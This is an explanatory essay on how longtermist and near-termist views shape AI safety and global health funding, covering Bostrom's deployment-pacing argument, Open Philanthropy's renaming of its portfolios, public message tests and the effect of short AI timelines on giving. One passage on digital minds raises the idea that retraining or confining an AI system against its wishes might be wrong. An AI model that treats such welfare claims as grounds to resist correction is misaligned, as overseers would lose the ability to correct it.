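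Bostrom expected safety work to progress fastest just after researchers have a system capable enough to be dangerous, because they could then study that system and use it in their research. He therefore advised developing the technology quickly and then pausing before deploying it widely, which he summarised as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, superintelligence is five years away, safety improves slowly until then, and the initial risk is 20% or 50%. If people could choose the pace, those alive today would do best to skip the five years and pause for 1.3 years at the end, launching 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would. A present-focused donor who believed this might fund efforts to speed AI up, which most longtermists would consider reckless.

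He listed many reasons why this doesn't translate directly into policy. A badly designed pause could drive the work into military programmes or less careful countries, and a temporary ban could become permanent. The interests of people alive today also conflict. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill gains from an early launch, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait for a safer one.

The mathematician Olle Häggström was appalled by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he objected that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, and that many care about future generations, whose interests the calculation leaves out. He thought nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also accused Bostrom of leaving himself a way to disown the conclusions if anyone complained. In a reply to similar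 criticism, Bostrom said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible view and was worth studying separately.

Häggström's point about preferences weakens the argument that anyone who counts only present people should want AI sooner, since respecting those people can include respecting their wish for the world to continue after them. Most near-termists also count children born in the next few decades, who gain much less from an early launch. Only the strict view, combined with a belief in radical life extension, recommends speed. Without life extension, Bostrom's 97% figure no longer holds and the risks Jones finds tolerable fall to single digits.

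Both extremes dislike the idea of a permanent ban on superintelligence. It would leave people alive today with ordinary lifespans, and many longtermists think it would waste most of civilisation's potential. One reader of Alexander's essay wrote that a total utilitarian would prefer a 1% chance of a glorious future across the galaxies, with extinction otherwise, to a guarantee of five billion years on Earth. The two sides disagree about how long it is worth waiting for safer AI, but work that makes AI safer without delaying it appeals to both.

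### Refuges and digital minds

The case for some projects depends on people who don't exist yet. A refuge, for example, is a shelter where a small group could survive a disaster that killed everyone else, and then rebuild. Suppose a refuge holds 1,000 people and there is a 1% chance of a pandemic that would kill everyone outside it. In expectation, the refuge saves ten present people, which bednets could do for about $45,000. If the survivors would rebuild civilisation, it also protects a trillion future lives in expectation, on Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate. Almost any working refuge would therefore be worth funding for a donor who counts future people, but no plausible refuge would be cheap enough for one who counts only present people.

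Other preparations for a collapse are less divisive. In the discussion of Alexander's essay, one reader cited ALLFED, which studies how to feed the world if a disaster destroys harvests, as something else that short-termists would undervalue. Another replied that such work is probably highly cost-effective even in the short term. That seems right in principle, because emergency food could save billions of people alive today after a nuclear war that came nowhere near killing everyone. The sharp disagreement is about measures that would save only the last few thousand people. These measures matter more for pandemics than for AI, since a shelter that keeps out a virus may not keep out a hostile superintelligence.

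Longtermists and short-termists may also differ on how long protection has to last. One commenter thought that longtermists want "existential security", a state in which the risk stays low permanently, while a thoughtful short-termist wants the lowest possible risk during their own lifetime. Thorstad's formula gives longtermists a reason to want lasting protection, because saving civilisation in this century is worth far less if something else destroys it in the next. In AI work, a longtermist might pay more for an international institution that takes thirty years to mature, and a short-termist for staff to monitor this year's models.

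The split over digital minds is less predictable, since a near-termist can care about any that exist soon. But most potential digital minds would exist later, and they might vastly outnumber humans. One person who replied to Barnes could imagine that the wellbeing of digital minds would come to seem more important than reducing the risk of misaligned AI, and that the two aims would conflict. For example, confining an AI system, deceiving it in tests and retraining it against its wishes might all make humans safer, but might all be wrong if the system could suffer. Someone who entered the field only to protect present humans would find that conflict easy to resolve, but a longtermist might not.

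### MacAskill's warning about fragile agreement

When MacAskill was asked whether near-termists and longtermists agree about what to do, he said "maybe", though he personally didn't think so. In his reply to Alexander, he warned that any agreement was "a very fragile state of affairs" that could end as more money went into reducing existential risk or as the evidence changed. He still thought a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years.

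MacAskill urged people to promote goals instead of means and to choose ideas they expected to still believe ten years later. He mentioned the health argument against meat and the 1970s movement against nuclear power, which left environmentalists hating what he considers one of the best clean technologies. He feared that people recruited by the threat to their own lives would overlook dangers other than extinction. Humanity might solve the alignment problem and then use AI to lock in bad values, which he thought would eliminate a large share of the future's expected value. The recruits might also become accelerationists, who want AI built faster, or drift away if progress slowed, which would damage their recruiters' reputation.

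The reasoning behind the worry about accelerationists has held up well. Bostrom's paper shows that someone can accept a high risk from AI, count only present people and, without contradiction, still want it soon. Binder (2021), who modelled the same choice earlier in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. Binder also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should take even bigger gambles. Spreading safety techniques might therefore not always reduce existential risk, since a developer who would have waited at a risk of 40% might launch once it fell to 15%. None of this shows how many people reason this way. The worry about people leaving remains untested, because AI progress has sped up since MacAskill wrote.

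One reader replied that people have to accept the arguments about AI either way, so beginning with longtermism only adds a step. The reader also doubted that many people who come to believe AI may kill them then choose a more pressing problem because they don't value future generations. That is probably true of people choosing careers, but less true of donors comparing causes, some of whom do make that choice. Thornley, of Shulman and Thornley, said on the Effective Altruism Forum that on their more optimistic figures, saving a present person by reducing existential risk costs about $9,000, roughly twice as much as saving one by preventing malaria. Another commenter put the cost at $325, assuming that $26 billion would cut the risk by one percentage point. The break-even calculation depends on the same disputed estimate of what a dollar achieves.

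Thornley was responding to *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, which defends a position close to Alexander's. The post argues that people don't need longtermism to see existential risk as a top priority, and need it even less to want to prevent smaller catastrophes. MacAskill's programme for better futures is probably the exception, but even there a longtermist must also be able to predict an action's effects, show that they will last, and compare them with the effects of other actions. The post suggests that, once worked out in detail, much of the programme will probably consist of things that others already support, such as stronger institutions and limits on concentrated power. On this view, studying particular problems, such as how to govern space, would be more useful than continuing to debate whether longtermism is true.

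This is a good answer to someone who thinks that every AI safety grant needs a philosophical justification. It doesn't show that the philosophy has no effect on which grants come first, and the author conceded that longtermism clearly affects how a funder weighs existential risks against other global catastrophes. Refuges and a thirty-year delay would also be hard to justify without longtermism. Another commenter said it is difficult to explain how Open Philanthropy came to fund AI safety and biosecurity without mentioning what people had written about longtermism.

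Another commenter's explanation reconciles the post with MacAskill's warning. The commenter argued that governments and other institutions currently neglect existential risks even by their own short-term standards, which leaves cheap opportunities that everyone should want somebody to take. As those institutions become more rational, they will take the opportunities themselves. Longtermists will then have to specialise in what only they value, such as ensuring that the future is large and that people don't spread wild animal suffering to other planets. The commenter guessed that this would take a few decades. If advanced AI arrives in the next few years, choices about how fast to deploy it and how to treat digital minds could divide longtermists from people focused on the present much sooner.

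## How and why Open Philanthropy renamed its longtermist portfolio

Open Philanthropy dropped the moral labels from its two main portfolios, "near-termist" in 2021 and "Longtermism" in 2023. It later renamed its AI programme and then itself. Staff publicly explained each change, usually by saying that the old name misled people about the organisation's work. The 2023 change also started an argument about whether the stated reason was the real one.

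| When | Old name | New name | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Near-termist portfolio | Global Health and Wellbeing | Two chief executives, one for each portfolio |
| Between May and September 2023 | Longtermism | Global Catastrophic Risks | Nothing in the strategy, according to staff |
| By September 2023 | Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism) | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building | A stated aim that mentions neither philosophy |
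| October 2025 | Potential Risks from Advanced AI | Navigating Transformative AI | More room for work on the benefits of AI |
| November 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving | Programmes became funds that other donors can support |

### "Near-termist" becomes "Global Health and Wellbeing"

In 2021 Karnofsky asked Alexander Berger to join him as co-chief executive. Berger already led most of the work that aimed for verifiable results within people's lifetimes, while Karnofsky had increasingly focused on the very long-run future. When Open Philanthropy announced the promotion, it also renamed Berger's portfolio "Global Health and Wellbeing". Staff felt that "near-termism" wrongly suggested that the team did not value future generations, and that the new name better described what the team was trying to improve.

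The announcement listed three differences between the teams. Berger's team gave more weight to evidence and track records, although it also funded some long shots, such as policy advocacy. It expected recognisable results within about ten years, whereas some of the premises behind longtermist work might stay unclear for decades. It judged grants by how much they would increase health or wellbeing, while Karnofsky's team judged them by how much they would raise the chance of a very long-lasting, positive future.

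Only the last of these differences is about values. The other two depend on how much people can find out, which can change even if nobody's moral views do. By early 2025 AI safety researchers could run informative experiments on capable systems, which made their field look a little more like Berger's side of the organisation. But the two chief executives had divided the staff between "longtermism" and "Global Health and Wellbeing". The 2021 change softened one label but made this division more formal, so someone who worked on AI only because it might kill her children still belonged to the longtermist half.

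### "Longtermism" becomes "Global Catastrophic Risks"

The second portfolio kept its name for two more years. On 10 May 2023, *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger, 2023) still referred to "our Longtermism portfolio". By 29 September, the organisation was recruiting for its "Global Catastrophic Risks" teams in a forum post that now carries its later name, *Open Philanthropy is hiring for multiple roles across our Global Catastrophic Risks* (Coefficient Giving, 2023). Open Philanthropy explained on the job descriptions page that this was the former Longtermism team and that it worked to prevent events that "might cause major harm on a global scale".

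Tom Barnes, who soon became the best-known critic of the name change, asked about it on 18 October in *AMA* (Coefficient Giving, Cotra and colleagues, 2023), a question-and-answer session for people thinking of applying. Ajeya Cotra, who by then led the grants for technical AI safety, replied six days later that nobody needs "a long-termist philosophical stance" to work on AI risks and biological risks, and that the organisation had wanted a name that reflected this. She said it had chosen the new name from a few contenders "after a survey process".

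Berger gave a slightly different reason the following March. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024), he linked to an older post about "longtermist" funding and explained in a footnote on the word that AI risk and biological risk "aren't only 'long-term' issues", because both could threaten many lives in the near future.

Cotra explained the change by the motives of the people who do the work, and Berger by when the harm might come. The two reasons fit together, since a danger that may come soon gives people who aren't longtermists a reason to work on it. But Berger's reason depends on reading "longtermism" as a claim about when disasters will happen, the misreading that van der Merwe and Stafforini had complained about. Cotra's is the better argument for the change because it doesn't depend on that misreading.

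Luke Muehlhauser, who led the AI governance grants, pointed out in the same session that "global catastrophic risks" was the original name for this part of the organisation. In its early years, Open Philanthropy used the name for one of the two types of cause it felt it knew well, the other being US policy. At that time, the phrase still referred to risks that could change humanity's very long-term trajectory. An August 2015 entry in Open Philanthropy's *Blog Posts* lists Nick Beckstead's essay "The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks" under the same heading. When the organisation brought the name back in 2023, it no longer used the earlier definition.

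Cotra said the new name did not mark "any sharp break" in how the teams operated or imply any particular change of strategy. Other changes at around the same time did not depend on the new name. Karnofsky left to work on AI safety full-time, and in July 2023 Berger took over as sole chief executive. From late 2022, staff reviewed how to divide money between the two portfolios. They decided to keep a higher funding bar for catastrophic risks than before, and to roughly double spending on them over the next few years if they could find enough grants that met it. Berger attributed these decisions to a fall in the organisation's assets, the loss of another large funder and the surge of interest in AI.

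The team that recruits and supports people in the field changed its name more than once. In March 2022 it was the "Longtermist EA Movement-Building team", led by Claire Zabel. "EA" is effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as possible. Zabel's update that month treated the time of "aligned longtermists" as the scarce resource (Zabel, 2022). The team then became Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism), and by September 2023 it was Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building.

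Open Philanthropy later described the team's aim as increasing "the number of people who aim to prevent catastrophic events", which can include people who are neither longtermists nor effective altruists. The team continued to fund much of what it had funded before. The September 2023 hiring round included jobs making grants to effective altruism groups at universities and to the wider community.

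### The changes of 2025

Open Philanthropy's AI programme kept the name "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence", the title of a brief investigation in 2015, until it became "Navigating Transformative AI" on 15 October 2025. According to Open Philanthropy's *AI Program Update* (2025), the old name and the organisation's focus on risk had led some people to think it opposed AI, or even technological progress in general. The new name was also meant to cover work on realising AI's benefits. A footnote gave two smaller reasons, that it is better to say what one is for than what one is against, and that the new name was shorter.

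The organisation said it was not leaving any area of grantmaking or changing how it evaluated grants. In a separate post for readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people think AI is likely to cause human extinction, Open Philanthropy added that its views on losing control of AI had not changed and that it still found extinction by that route "scarily plausible". But it was potentially interested in "better futures", MacAskill's programme for improving the future if humanity survives. Barnes had complained that a label about catastrophes leaves this work out. Two years later the AI programme chose a name that could include it, though nearly all the money would still go to reducing risk.

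On 18 November 2025 the whole organisation became Coefficient Giving, partly because people kept confusing it with others. A staff member wrote in a Coefficient Giving forum post that some journalists had thought Open Philanthropy was part of OpenAI, and some potential grantees had thought it was part of the Open Society Foundations. The larger reason was that the organisation wanted to advise more donors. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported directing more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice as much in 2025 by the time of the announcement.

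With this renaming, the organisation also turned each programme into a fund that outside donors can support without supporting the rest. It accepted that the resulting split of money between causes might differ somewhat from the one it would have chosen itself.

The capacity-building programme's work is now split between the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund, rather than having its own fund. The latter also supports effective altruism projects concerned with catastrophic risks. The team's members, structure and tasks have not changed. A donor who cares only about AI can now help people enter that field through the AI fund, while general community work is funded separately.

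### Changed beliefs about AI

One explanation for the 2023 renaming is that people at Open Philanthropy came to believe the danger was close, so "longtermism" no longer described why they worked on it. The best evidence is a memo that Zabel wrote for retreat attendees in July 2022 and published on the Effective Altruism Forum on 2 June 2023, a few months before the new names appeared. Zabel (2023), in *EA and Longtermism*, stressed that this was her own hypothesis, not the organisation's position.

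Zabel was writing about how to recruit people to work on existential risk. Many people already doing so had first become effective altruists, then longtermists, and only then concluded that they should work on AI or pandemics, and they tended to lead newcomers along the same path. She asked them to imagine waking up with no memory of that path and hearing for the first time that existential risks might be imminent. She doubted that they would invent effective altruism and longtermism as the best way to get others to help. Both involve caring about strangers in a quantitative way, and longtermism also involves thinking about beings who may live very far away in time and space. Someone who already believes that a few people's reckless use of technology could kill their family has reason to help without doing either.

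Zabel thought the longer path had made more sense a decade earlier, when the risks seemed less likely to arise soon. Since then, AI had advanced visibly, more credible people had argued for worrying about it, and Covid-19 had shown that pandemics were a serious threat and that respected institutions could handle one badly. She added bracketed updates when she published the memo, and wrote in one that the point about AI progress seemed much more true in 2023 than when she first made it, and now mattered more to her than the others.

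Other senior staff were changing their views in the same direction. In 2022, Cotra had moved her median date for transformative AI from 2052 to about 2040. Berger wrote that some colleagues had expected the recent breakthroughs but he had been more surprised. The continued rapid advances led him to expect AI to be more transformative, and so to put more weight on avoiding bad outcomes.

Changed beliefs therefore explain why the old name seemed less and less suitable, but they don't explain the timing of the change in mid-2023 very well. The name had been somewhat inaccurate for years by then. In 2018 Karnofsky had allowed that benefits to the current generation could be enough to justify reducing catastrophic risks, and Cotra said the teams had already been operating in the same way "for the last while".

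### Reputation after the FTX collapse

In November 2023, a few weeks after Cotra had answered his question, Barnes suggested a different explanation. He wrote that effective altruist organisations were moving from longtermism to global catastrophic risks and guessed that the reason was "almost entirely" public relations, though he described himself as pretty uncertain. His evidence included the new name of Zabel's old team and conversations with people in the field, and he linked to several posts, including Zabel's memo.

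His objection was partly about honesty. He thought it was probably wrong to persuade people to do something for one reason while privately wanting them to do it for another. If the organisations' motives were still longtermist, a new label chosen for marketing was "somewhat deceptive". He also found the speed of the change disorienting. In August 2022 the community had enthusiastically promoted MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, and about a year later it seemed to be disowning the word "longtermism" without saying why.

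There had been reason to worry about reputation. In late 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was exposed as a fraud. He was a prominent effective altruist, and his Future Fund had quickly become a major source of money for work on catastrophic risks. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had expected the fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. He also wrote that Open Philanthropy had never received money from FTX.

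Berger was thinking about appearances in this period, so reputation plausibly played some part in the renaming, although he did not connect the two. He regretted not having objected to a grant for Wytham Abbey, a grand house near Oxford that a charity bought to host events. Critics mocked it as an "effective altruist castle", and he thought the episode had damaged many people who had nothing to do with the purchase. Some journalists also questioned whether Open Philanthropy had too much influence over AI policy. For 2024 he planned to look for "a little more independence" from the effective altruism community and its brand, which the organisation could not control.

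Zabel replied to Barnes, "This isn't mostly a PR thing for me." She pointed out that she had drafted and shared her memo in the summer of 2022, before MacAskill's book launched and several months before FTX collapsed. Since then, shorter AI timelines had moved her "substantially" further towards the term "GCR".

The memo also supports her in another way. Her counterarguments include reputation as a reason to keep using effective altruism as an introduction, since the movement was known for helping the global poor, and this made existential risk seem less strange. She thought this advantage had shrunk a lot and might have disappeared, but she did not describe effective altruism as a brand that everyone needed to abandon.

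In March 2024, Open Philanthropy's health side still had a programme called Effective Altruism (Global Health and Wellbeing). If the aim in 2023 had been to distance the organisation from a damaged brand, that name should have been changed too. This is only moderate evidence, because Bankman-Fried had mostly funded work on catastrophic risks, so the longtermist half of the organisation was closer to the scandal.

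Zabel's dates show that a senior staff member wanted a change of emphasis before FTX failed, but not why the organisation acted a year later or what the people who approved the new name were thinking. Open Philanthropy also went further than she had recommended by removing "Longtermism" from the name of an entire portfolio. She wanted a "medium-sized reallocation" of recruiting effort away from effective altruism, and explicitly rejected the idea that people should stop using "EA" and "longtermism".

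Another person who replied to Barnes thought Zabel's memo was itself about presentation, since she had asked how to get *other people* to work on existential risk. This critic still considered the new label more honest than some earlier messaging. Writers such as Scott Alexander had told people to worry about AI because it might kill them and everyone they know. The critic found this misleading from people who took only total extinction seriously and ignored disasters that would leave a few survivors. A funder that says it works on global catastrophes at least has to care about those disasters too.

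Zabel had the opposite worry about honesty from Barnes. She found it "a bit dicey" to introduce people to effective altruism as a general search for ways to do good while confidently expecting them to end up working on existential risk. Which of them is right depends on the speaker. Someone who would lose interest in AI safety on deciding that future generations don't matter is leaving out their main reason if they talk only about the present danger. But if they would carry on regardless, the present danger is their real reason, and they don't need a long introduction to moral philosophy to explain it. Open Philanthropy employed both kinds of people and had to choose one name that worked for all of them.

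Cotra mentioned a survey process but did not say who took part or what they were asked, which is the information most likely to settle the matter. Her account is close to complete if staff chose the name that best described their work, but Barnes has a stronger case if outsiders rated how attractive each name sounded. There is also no public account of any discussions Berger had with Tuna and Moskovitz, who had recently become more involved in the organisation's decisions.

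The public comments are also an imperfect guide. One person who broadly agreed with Zabel's memo deliberately voiced some disagreement, because people have an incentive not to contradict a potential funder. Few grantees would want to accuse Open Philanthropy of rebranding to protect itself, so the small number of accusations doesn't show that few people suspected this motive.

Reputation may well have affected the timing and probably made the old name easier to give up. But Barnes's "almost entirely" goes well beyond his evidence, which mostly showed that organisations were changing their language, not why. His claim is also hard to reconcile with a memo from before the scandal.

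### A wider coalition

An AI safety researcher who was not a longtermist gave Barnes a different answer. The researcher disliked the phrase "PR concerns" because it implied that everyone doing the work was a longtermist and that "global catastrophic risks" was a story for outsiders. People without longtermist views already worked in the field, and the researcher expected many more to join. A label that included them would help build a coalition "in a very tangible sense".

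Open Philanthropy was short of staff in 2023. According to Berger, its grants for catastrophic risks had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the staff who made them had only doubled. The teams were turning down promising projects because nobody had time to investigate them. The September hiring post, which used the new names, advertised more than 20 positions. A hardware engineer or a Washington lobbyist might have skipped an advertisement from a "Longtermism" team, assuming that it wanted people with a particular philosophy. In the job description for AI governance, Open Philanthropy asked applicants to be "broadly sympathetic" to the programme's premises and pointed them to several essays about AI, but did not ask for their views on the distant future.

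This explanation fits Cotra's answer best and also fits the timing, but it overlaps with the other two. Shorter timelines created a larger group of people who were worried about AI without being longtermists, and a scandal attached to effective altruism made it harder to recruit them under the old name. Trying to attract new people is also a kind of public relations, but it differs from what Barnes alleged because the message is true of the people it is meant to attract.

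Zabel thought the strongest argument against her own proposal was that she knew relatively few people working full-time on AI or biological risks who had come to the field through concern about existential risk alone, though this seemed less true to her in 2023 than it had in 2022. A surprisingly large share of the people doing valuable work had started in effective altruism.

Some of her readers thought there was a good reason for this. Jelle Donders argued that people looking for the most useful thing to do will take up existential risk for as long as it is a top priority, but people recruited to work on existential risk won't necessarily look for something better. Ollie Base imagined that effective altruists in the early 2010s had stopped explaining their principles and simply told everyone to give to effective charities. That would have been an easier message, but the movement might have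 taken much longer to notice AI. Nick Laing doubted that fear of extinction without a philosophy behind it would get people to devote their lives to the cause, though he suggested that somebody try it.

Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, made a similar change when it renamed its cause area "creating a better future" to "reducing global catastrophic risks". One of its researchers told Barnes that the decision "really was not based on PR". The organisation wanted each cause area to suit donors with different values. One donor might give to reduce catastrophic risks for the sake of future generations, and another because it seemed the best way to help people alive today. Giving What We Can intended the new name to cover both, and was still willing to recommend projects that made sense only to a longtermist.

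The researcher has some credibility on this question because they found longtermism very compelling and were disappointed by the general move away from it. But Giving What We Can did not choose the same label as Open Philanthropy independently. The researcher said that the arguments in several posts, including Zabel's, were a large part of the motivation. Open Philanthropy also recommended a $600,000 grant to Giving What We Can as part of its work to support the community focused on catastrophic risks.

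### How the public receives the labels

When Barnes wrote his post, there was little published evidence that the new label was better for public relations. A researcher from Rethink Priorities replied that nobody seemed to have compared the alternatives directly, and that such tests often produced surprising results. The earlier evidence did not favour abandoning "longtermism" either. In his 2022 reply to Alexander, MacAskill cited message tests by Rethink Priorities in which longtermism and existential risk did about equally well with educated members of the public.

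Rethink Priorities then set out to test the labels. In its proposal on Manifund, a site where people raise money for projects, it said the debate had mostly rested on speculation. Open Philanthropy also funded the work. Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research* records a grant of $88,240 in April 2024 from the capacity-building team, at least six months after that team had changed its own name. The grant shows that the team cared about how labels sound, and suggests that it did not think it had settled the question when it dropped its old name.

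Rethink Priorities ran three pilot studies. In one, about 2,100 American adults rated the names of several ideas, short descriptions of them, or both. Longtermism did poorly whether people saw the name, the description or both. More people picked it as their least favourite than any other item, and fewer picked it as their favourite. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well in all three cases.

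In another study, about 1,200 British adults rated names and descriptions on a seven-point scale, from disliking a great deal to liking a great deal. The last column shows an estimate of how many people would rate AI safety above each other item.

| Label | Average rating out of 7 | People expected to rate AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
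| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

On average, people liked longtermism slightly more than they disliked it, but it came last by a clear margin. They most wanted to learn more about global catastrophic risk reduction and least wanted to learn more about longtermism.

The wording may have produced part of the gap. In the American study, the description of catastrophic risk reduction listed familiar threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and asteroid impacts, while the description of longtermism was abstract and mentioned a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away". Each participant also rated several ideas together, which encourages comparison and may exaggerate the differences. Rethink Priorities warned against relying heavily on the results until it had tried other wordings and larger samples.

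It also checked whether people could have predicted the results. On Manifold, a site where users bet on future events, the majority got four of six questions about the studies wrong. But they correctly expected Americans to prefer "existential risk reduction" to "longtermism", giving this a 70% chance. Somebody choosing a name in 2023 could therefore have guessed that almost any label about risk would be more popular than "longtermism".

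"Global catastrophic risk" may do well partly because it doesn't mention extinction. In the remaining pilot, about 1,400 American adults saw one of two descriptions of each cause. For AI, the milder description was about making advanced systems safe through research and regulation, and the more controversial one mentioned the extinction of humanity. Across the eight causes, people generally liked the controversial descriptions less, although the difference varied widely and there was none for pandemics.

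In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI rather than labels. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans short statements on six themes. In each of 15 questions, people picked the most and least compelling of four statements. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk came last overall. Even among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk ranked only fourth. The method only compares messages, so it can't show that people find warnings about extinction unpersuasive in absolute terms. But the low ranking is a bad sign for Zabel's suggested message, that "you and your loved ones might literally die", as a way to win over the general public.

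Zabel, however, wanted to persuade a small number of capable people to change careers, not to win over the general public. A message that doesn't interest most people could still persuade that smaller group. None of the four studies sampled the engineers, policy specialists and wealthy donors whom Open Philanthropy most wanted to reach. They could react more or less favorably to the word "longtermism" than the average British or American adult.

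## How short AI timelines affect global health giving

AI forecasts have also begun to influence how quickly Coefficient Giving spends money on people who are sick or poor today. In December 2025 it planned to give $175 million to the programmes GiveWell recommends, a little over a tenth of its expected giving for 2026 (*Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026*, 2025). On 23 July 2026 it raised the figure to $1 billion, nearly as much as it had committed to GiveWell's recommendations over the previous decade.

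It also lowered its funding bar for health and wellbeing work from about 2,000x to about 1,000x, which in its own units raised the most it would pay for a healthy year from $50 to $100. At 1,000x, each dollar must do at least as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

### Why Coefficient Giving is spending faster

The most important reason to spend sooner was that Coefficient Giving expects Good Ventures and other donors to give much more to global health in the coming years. As they do, the cheapest opportunities to save lives will run out, so a funder can save more lives by spending before then. Charities also need time to hire staff and expand into new regions before they can use much larger sums.

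The second reason was the prospect of transformative AI. If people manage it safely, Coefficient Giving expects it could make the world "massively richer" and reduce the need for health and development aid. Money saved for later might then do little good. A higher probability of transformative AI and an earlier date both favour faster spending. Alexander Berger and Otis Reid, who leads the health and wellbeing work, have different timelines. The third reason was that Good Ventures has long preferred to spend faster.

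AI also explains the first reason. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that the expected increase in giving would come mainly from stock market listings planned by Anthropic and OpenAI. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that these would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Berger said that if the donors gave away a tenth of that each year, they would spend as much as four or five Gates Foundations.

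Both the money available and the need for it therefore depend on what happens with AI. If the AI industry stalls, its shares may fall and the new donors may never appear, while malaria continues to kill children. Coefficient Giving would then have spent money at the 1,000x bar when the same money could later have done twice as much good. If AI companies prosper but poor countries change slowly, the plan works well, because charities will have grown in time to use the new money. If AI ends most poverty and disease within a few years, spending early will have saved people who would otherwise have died before then, but much of the charities' extra capacity will be useless.

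Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) acknowledges that the bet is risky. The organisation thought the new funding was as likely to greatly exceed its expectations as to be low or zero. By then it was extending the surge to its whole health and wellbeing portfolio. Its stated reasons were future funding and the time charities need to grow, and it did not mention AI timelines.

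GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) explains the organization's growth by describing a research team that had doubled in two years, a search for larger grants and urgent gaps left by cuts to foreign aid. It doesn't mention AI timelines either. GiveWell had lowered its threshold from 8 to 6 times its benchmark earlier in the year. AI timelines therefore probably affected the size of the July decision more than its direction.

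### Benefits that arrive too late

The case for speed is easiest to see with a programme whose benefits arrive evenly over 20 years. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance of a change that makes all the remaining benefits moot. The change could be a catastrophe that kills the people the programme helps, or a boom that makes them so rich that they no longer need it. The chance that neither has happened is 90% after one year, 35% after ten and 12% after 20. The average over the whole period is

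(0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9²⁰) / 20 ≈ 0.40,

so the programme keeps about 40% of its value. A programme that pays off evenly over two years keeps about 86%. If the slow programme looked twice as good before anyone considered AI, the fast one is now slightly better.

The table shows the share of value that survives under other assumptions. The lowest yearly chance, 1.4%, comes from GiveWell's 2022 model, which discounted future benefits by 4% a year, including 1.4 percentage points for the risk of major upheavals of any kind.

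| Yearly chance of a change that ends the benefits | Benefits spread over 2 years | Benefits spread over 20 years | Benefits only in years 11 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 98% | 87% | 80% |
| 5% | 93% | 61% | 46% |
| 10% | 86% | 40% | 20% |
| 20% | 72% | 20% | 4% |

At a constant 10% chance a year, the change is as likely as not to come within seven years. Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation corresponds to about 5% a year. But full automation would not immediately make a farmer in Malawi rich. If its benefits took five years to reach her, a 20-year programme would keep 61% of its value at the 10% rate instead of 40%, though a catastrophe might affect her without such a delay.

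The calculation also applies to money a funder keeps. A dollar invested at 5% a year grows to $1.63 in ten years. If there is a 10% chance each year that health aid becomes unnecessary or impossible, the dollar has only a 35% chance of still being useful by then, so its expected value is 57 cents. Under these assumptions, waiting is better than giving now only if the investment earns more than about 11% a year or the funder expects to find much better opportunities later.

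### A child saved from malaria

It can be hard to say when a benefit arrives. A malaria bednet handed out this year may prevent a child's death next year, but the child gains the 60 or so years of life that follow. If those years count as benefits spread evenly over that time, bednets keep only 15% of their value at the 10% rate, which makes them one of the slowest programmes a donor could choose.

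That measure is wrong if AI goes well. Higher wages from better schooling may mean little to someone AI has already made rich, but a child who survived malaria still has her life ahead of her, and loses those years only if AI goes badly. Suppose transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, and a 10% chance of killing everyone when it arrives. A child with 60 years left in an ordinary lifespan can still expect to live about 55 of them. If the chance of catastrophe is 50%, she can expect about 34.

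The child might also live much longer. With the 1,400 extra years that Bostrom supposes, she would have about 150 expected years even with a 90% chance of catastrophe, more than twice what she would have had without AI. Bednets keep most of their value even with ordinary lifespans, unless catastrophe is very likely, so a donor can have reason to buy them without believing that lives will become this long.

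Short timelines therefore strengthen the case for saving lives relative to raising incomes. Cash that helps a family earn more for 20 years loses most of its value under the 10% assumption, because a good outcome makes the extra income trivial and a bad one ends it. Saving a life keeps its value if the outcome is good, and may become much more valuable.

The important date for a life-saving programme is when it prevents deaths. Bed nets that will protect children in 2027 are fast, even though the children may live into the 2090s. Research on a malaria vaccine that nobody will receive until 2038 is slow, because by then AI may have cured the disease or killed the people who would have caught it. The research might still be the better grant if it would save enough lives and transformative AI turned out to be far away.

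### Whether short timelines favour fast programmes

An individual donor can reach the same conclusion without a formula. *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025) is by a biologist in their thirties who had pledged part of their income to charity and felt they had no skills to offer in AI safety. ScienceMon reasoned that if superintelligence came soon and went horribly, they would not be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it went wonderfully, nobody would need the help that badly. Both possibilities pushed them towards giving aggressively to global health straight away.

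Caleb Maresca replied that AI could instead replace almost all human labour, leaving billions of people without work or savings while the owners of capital earned high returns. Donors who had saved would then have more to give when many more people needed it. Investments might earn more than 11% a year in such a world, so Maresca's objection holds within the model if the scenario is likely enough. Tristan Cook thought capital was more likely to become useless. He guessed that the most probable outcome was human extinction or disempowerment, and that even most good outcomes would look too strange for ordinary wealth to matter much.

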